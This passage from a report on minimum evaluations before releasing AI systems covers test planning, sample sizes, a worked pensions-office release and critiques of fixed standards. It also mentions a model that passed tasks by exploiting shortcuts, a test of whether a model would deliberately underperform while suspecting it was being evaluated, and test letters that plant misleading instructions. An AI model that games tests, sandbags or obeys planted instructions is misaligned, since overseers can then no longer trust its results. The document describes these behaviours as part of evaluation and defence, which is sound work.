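| Staged release with a rollback trigger | Microsoft's teams commonly widen access in steps | Sound reasoning, few published results |

### What to write down before testing

The description of the intended use can fit on a page. It should state who will use the system, what they will do with its output, which requests the system should pass to a person, and which failures the organisation can't accept. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers for similar details, including the contexts to which their results apply. According to a summary by UK AISI, France's institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited time and staff to first settle which decision the results will inform. A team can then drop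 any test whose result would not change that decision.

For each type of severe failure, the team needs to set a maximum rate, a number of cases and a number of failures allowed. It should also set the number of runs in advance. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, describes how launch pressure can turn ten planned trials into five reported ones. A written plan lets people see that five trials are missing, though it doesn't prevent the team from leaving them out.

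One named person should decide on the release and answer for any failures, and testers should be able to reach that person directly. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report notable disagreements about the results and how much time they allowed for interpreting them before deployment. An adopter can keep the same record internally. If someone overrides a failed threshold, the reason should be recorded so that it is available when the next version arrives.

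### How to run the tests

The International Network suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, so that the final cases stay held out while a team tunes its system. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for a release decision. If an office has 600 letters, a 30% share leaves 180 for the final test, and 180 cases without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1.7%. It makes more sense to work out how many final cases the claim needs, set those aside, and tune on the rest.

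The targeted cases must stay separate from the random sample, because mixing them in would make the failure rate look higher than it will be in use. One run per case is enough for the random sample, where new cases are more informative than repeats, but each targeted case should be run several times. If the system fails on a targeted case one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, and five runs have a 67% chance.

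Evaluators need to check the test itself as well as the grader. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors to prove that a person or leading model can complete at least one sample, to write tests for any custom scoring program, and to read the logs for technical faults. Reading successful runs can matter as much as reading failures. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, where the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about six hours when those successes were excluded.

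The final test should use the same supplier, settings, instructions and tools as the product. The International Network warns that suppliers may offer different capabilities under the same model name, and advises comparing a few early results with published ones to catch a badly configured server. If the product relies on people to catch errors, the team also has to test whether the product's output helps them do that. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that none of the 16 alignment benchmarks they examined scored this.

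### A worked release

Suppose a city pensions office receives 200 letters a day. An AI assistant drafts the replies, and clerks read and sign them. The supplier will withdraw the assistant's current model in three months, and the office has chosen a replacement.

The office writes down that the assistant may answer questions about payments, forms and deadlines, but must pass disputes about entitlement to a specialist. A draft contains a severe error if it gives a wrong amount or deadline, reveals another person's details, or wrongly tells someone that no pension is due. The head of correspondence will decide whether to release the assistant. The office will accept severe errors in at most 0.5% of drafts. At that rate, the clerks would have one to catch on an average day.

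By the formula for clean tests, ruling out a severe error rate above 0.5% takes about 600 letters if none fails, or about 950 if one does. The office must choose between these tests before it starts. If it began with 600 letters and continued to 950 only after a failure, a model with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would have about a 7.5% chance of passing, rather than 5%. The office chooses 950 letters and allows one failure, because a new model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 75% chance of passing that test, compared with 55% for the shorter one.

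The office also wants to know whether ordinary quality will fall. Showing that the new model is at most two points worse than the old one takes about 1,550 shared cases if the two disagree on 10% of them. This assumes a one-sided 5% test and 80% power when the models are equally good. With 600 cases, the office could support a margin of about three points, and with its 950 letters, about 2.6. It sets the margin at three because clerks can easily correct a clumsy sentence. If a three-point loss were unacceptable, the office would have to read another 600 letters to support a two-point margin.

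The plan looks like this:

| Test | Amount | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted letters | 60 letters, five runs each | No severe errors |
| Clerks' checks | 40 drafts with planted severe errors | Clerks find at least 34 |
| Random letters, severe errors | 950 recent letters, one run each | At most one |
| Random letters, comparison | The same 950, with drafts from both models | New model at most three points worse |
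| First live stage | 200 drafts | Return to the old model after two severe errors |

The office runs the targeted letters first because they are the most likely to lead to fixes. Staff write them about bereavements, overpayments and people with the same name, and a few contain instructions meant to mislead the assistant. When the new model quotes last year's deadline in one run, the office corrects the stored text and reruns the whole set. It opens the 950 random letters, its held-out cases, only after it has stopped making changes.

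The clerks' test takes place during normal work, and a supervisor holds back the drafts with planted errors so that none are sent out. The clerks find 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%, but with so few drafts the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 96%.

Experienced staff then read the two drafts for each random letter without knowing which model wrote which. At eight minutes a letter, four people need about four working days. With human readers, the office doesn't have to correct for a model grader's mistakes, but people can miss errors too. If they miss a tenth of the severe ones, the office needs about 1,055 letters instead of 950 to make the same claim. It can estimate how many they miss by planting errors in their pile as well.

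Suppose the readers overlook almost nothing and find one severe error from the new model. On 45 letters only the new model's draft is acceptable, and on 50 only the old model's is. The new model is about half a percentage point worse in the sample, and the 95% lower limit on the difference is 2.2 points worse. It passes the test with a three-point margin but would have failed with a two-point margin.

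The office can now claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the new model's drafts contain a severe error. It can claim with the same confidence that the new model's share of acceptable drafts is less than three percentage points below the old model's. Both claims apply to letters like the recent ones and to the system exactly as tested. The office can't claim that the error rate is 0.1%, although the rate in the sample was roughly that. If clerks catch 90% of real errors, as they did planted ones, fewer than 0.05% of letters will go out with a severe error, or at most about one every ten working days. This estimate is less certain, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

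The head of correspondence approves a first stage in which the new model drafts 20 letters a day for ten working days. Staff read all 200 drafts for severe errors, separately from the clerks' usual check. If the live error rate is 2%, perhaps because of a faulty connection to the pension records, the rollback trigger has a 91% chance of stopping the release. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. At 0.5%, the trigger would stop the release only about a quarter of the time, so this stage catches large faults but cannot replace the 950 letters.

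The old letters can't show whether people are writing about anything new, whether the live system behaves like the tested one, or whether clerks become less careful once most drafts look right, so the first stage has to check all three. The supervisor can repeat the planted-error test after a month. The office should also count how many recipients write back because they didn't understand the reply. It has to do all of this while the old model is still available, because after the supplier withdraws it, a rollback would mean that clerks write 200 letters a day themselves.

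### How the minimum grows with the stakes

The same components apply to less and more dangerous uses, but the amount of evidence changes a great deal. The limits here are examples:

| Use | Limit for severe failures | Clean random cases | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid for staff who rewrite the text | 3% | About 100 | A short trial with staff |
| Letter assistant with clerks checking | 0.5% | About 600 | A test of the clerks and a staged release |
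| Medical advice to the public | 0.1% | About 3,000 | Tests with lay users, clinical review, and a study of patients |
| Frontier model, catastrophic misuse | Too low to measure by sampling | No practical number | Tests of dangerous abilities, attacks on safeguards, and outside testers |

A small evaluation can be enough for a drafting aid because its users see every mistake and can stop using it. The team still needs its list of intolerable failures, since users' editing can't prevent the harm done when an assistant sends confidential notes to the wrong person.

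For medical advice, 3,000 acceptable answers would support a claim about the answers, but users can misunderstand a correct answer. To rule out dangerous misunderstandings in more than 1% of users, a developer would need to test about 300 users and find no such misunderstandings. Test users who act out symptoms may also behave differently from sick people. If the system is meant to improve patients' health, the developer also needs the later stages of testing that Raman and colleagues recommend, because no sample of answers can show that patients' health improves.

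At the top of the scale, the developer is usually trying to show that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards will hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks NIST for separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose models, because practices developed for these models are less relevant to narrower systems. The forum represents large developers, who would have to follow the guidance, but the distinction is sensible because the pensions office has no reason to spend weeks testing whether its model could help design a pathogen.

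Outside scrutiny can also increase with the stakes. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" proposed by AVERI, the nonprofit institute. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, roughly what leading developers allow now. When results are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in its report.

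### The worry about box-ticking

Any fixed minimum lets teams look careful without being careful. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warn in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that standards alone are insufficient and may even do harm, and they want standards to be part of a framework that adapts as models and risks change. In the car industry, Volkswagen knew how regulators would test its diesel cars and manipulated the emissions results. McCaslin and colleagues use that case to argue for more transparency, but it also shows that a company can game a fixed test it knows in advance.

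Even honest testers can drift towards measuring what is easy to score, a concern the International Network raises about automated grading. A pensions office might count spelling mistakes and reply times because a program can measure them, and neglect to check whether a widow could understand its letters.

NIST's more recent work moves away from a common test. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. In a separate draft on AI measurement, NIST acknowledges that it could never address every application individually.

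These critics are right about fixed tests and fixed pass marks. A national rule of "600 cases" would be excessive for a drafting aid and far too weak for a medical chatbot. The ten components avoid some of this danger because each organisation has to supply the content. But a careless team can still list only failures it knows its system won't commit, or set a limit that any model would meet. Ontario's ministry, for example, scored AI scribes on accuracy but gave it little weight. A written minimum lets an auditor, a manager or a customer see a lax limit and object to it.

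We do not know whether such a list prevents failures in practice. Madeyski and colleagues call for research on how well combinations of good practices work, which is also needed outside literature screening. A useful study would follow several hundred releases, record which components each team used, and count the severe failures afterwards. Even this comparison could mislead, because teams that adopt the full list are probably more careful in other ways. Until such a study is done, an organisation should add every failure it finds in use to its targeted set, so that the list reflects its own experience.

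### Whether any minimum is enough for severe risks

Other critics think the components are too weak for the worst risks, even if a developer applies them carefully. Ruling out a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations would take about 30 million test conversations without one, and those conversations would have to include the attackers and circumstances that cause it. So the developer has to rely on indirect evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards, which can overstate or understate the risk.

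OpenAI gives examples of tests that underestimate a model's capability and tests that overestimate it. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The shortcuts in METR's test of GPT-5.4 made the model look more capable than it was. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but this is only partly reassuring because 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

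Staged release also fails when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). McCaslin and colleagues point out that decisions to release open-weight models are often irreversible because anyone can copy the weights. A rollback trigger is useless in that case, so the developer has to gather all the evidence before release.

These critics have the stronger argument about what a pass means, because no short evaluation can establish that a frontier model won't contribute to a catastrophe. A failure is much more informative. For example, SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to fix a fault before launch. For severe risks, a developer should therefore treat failing the minimal evaluation as grounds for stopping a release, but never treat passing it as enough to approve one. Approval should also depend on precautions that would limit the damage if the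 tests were wrong, such as restricted access, monitoring and keeping the weights secure.
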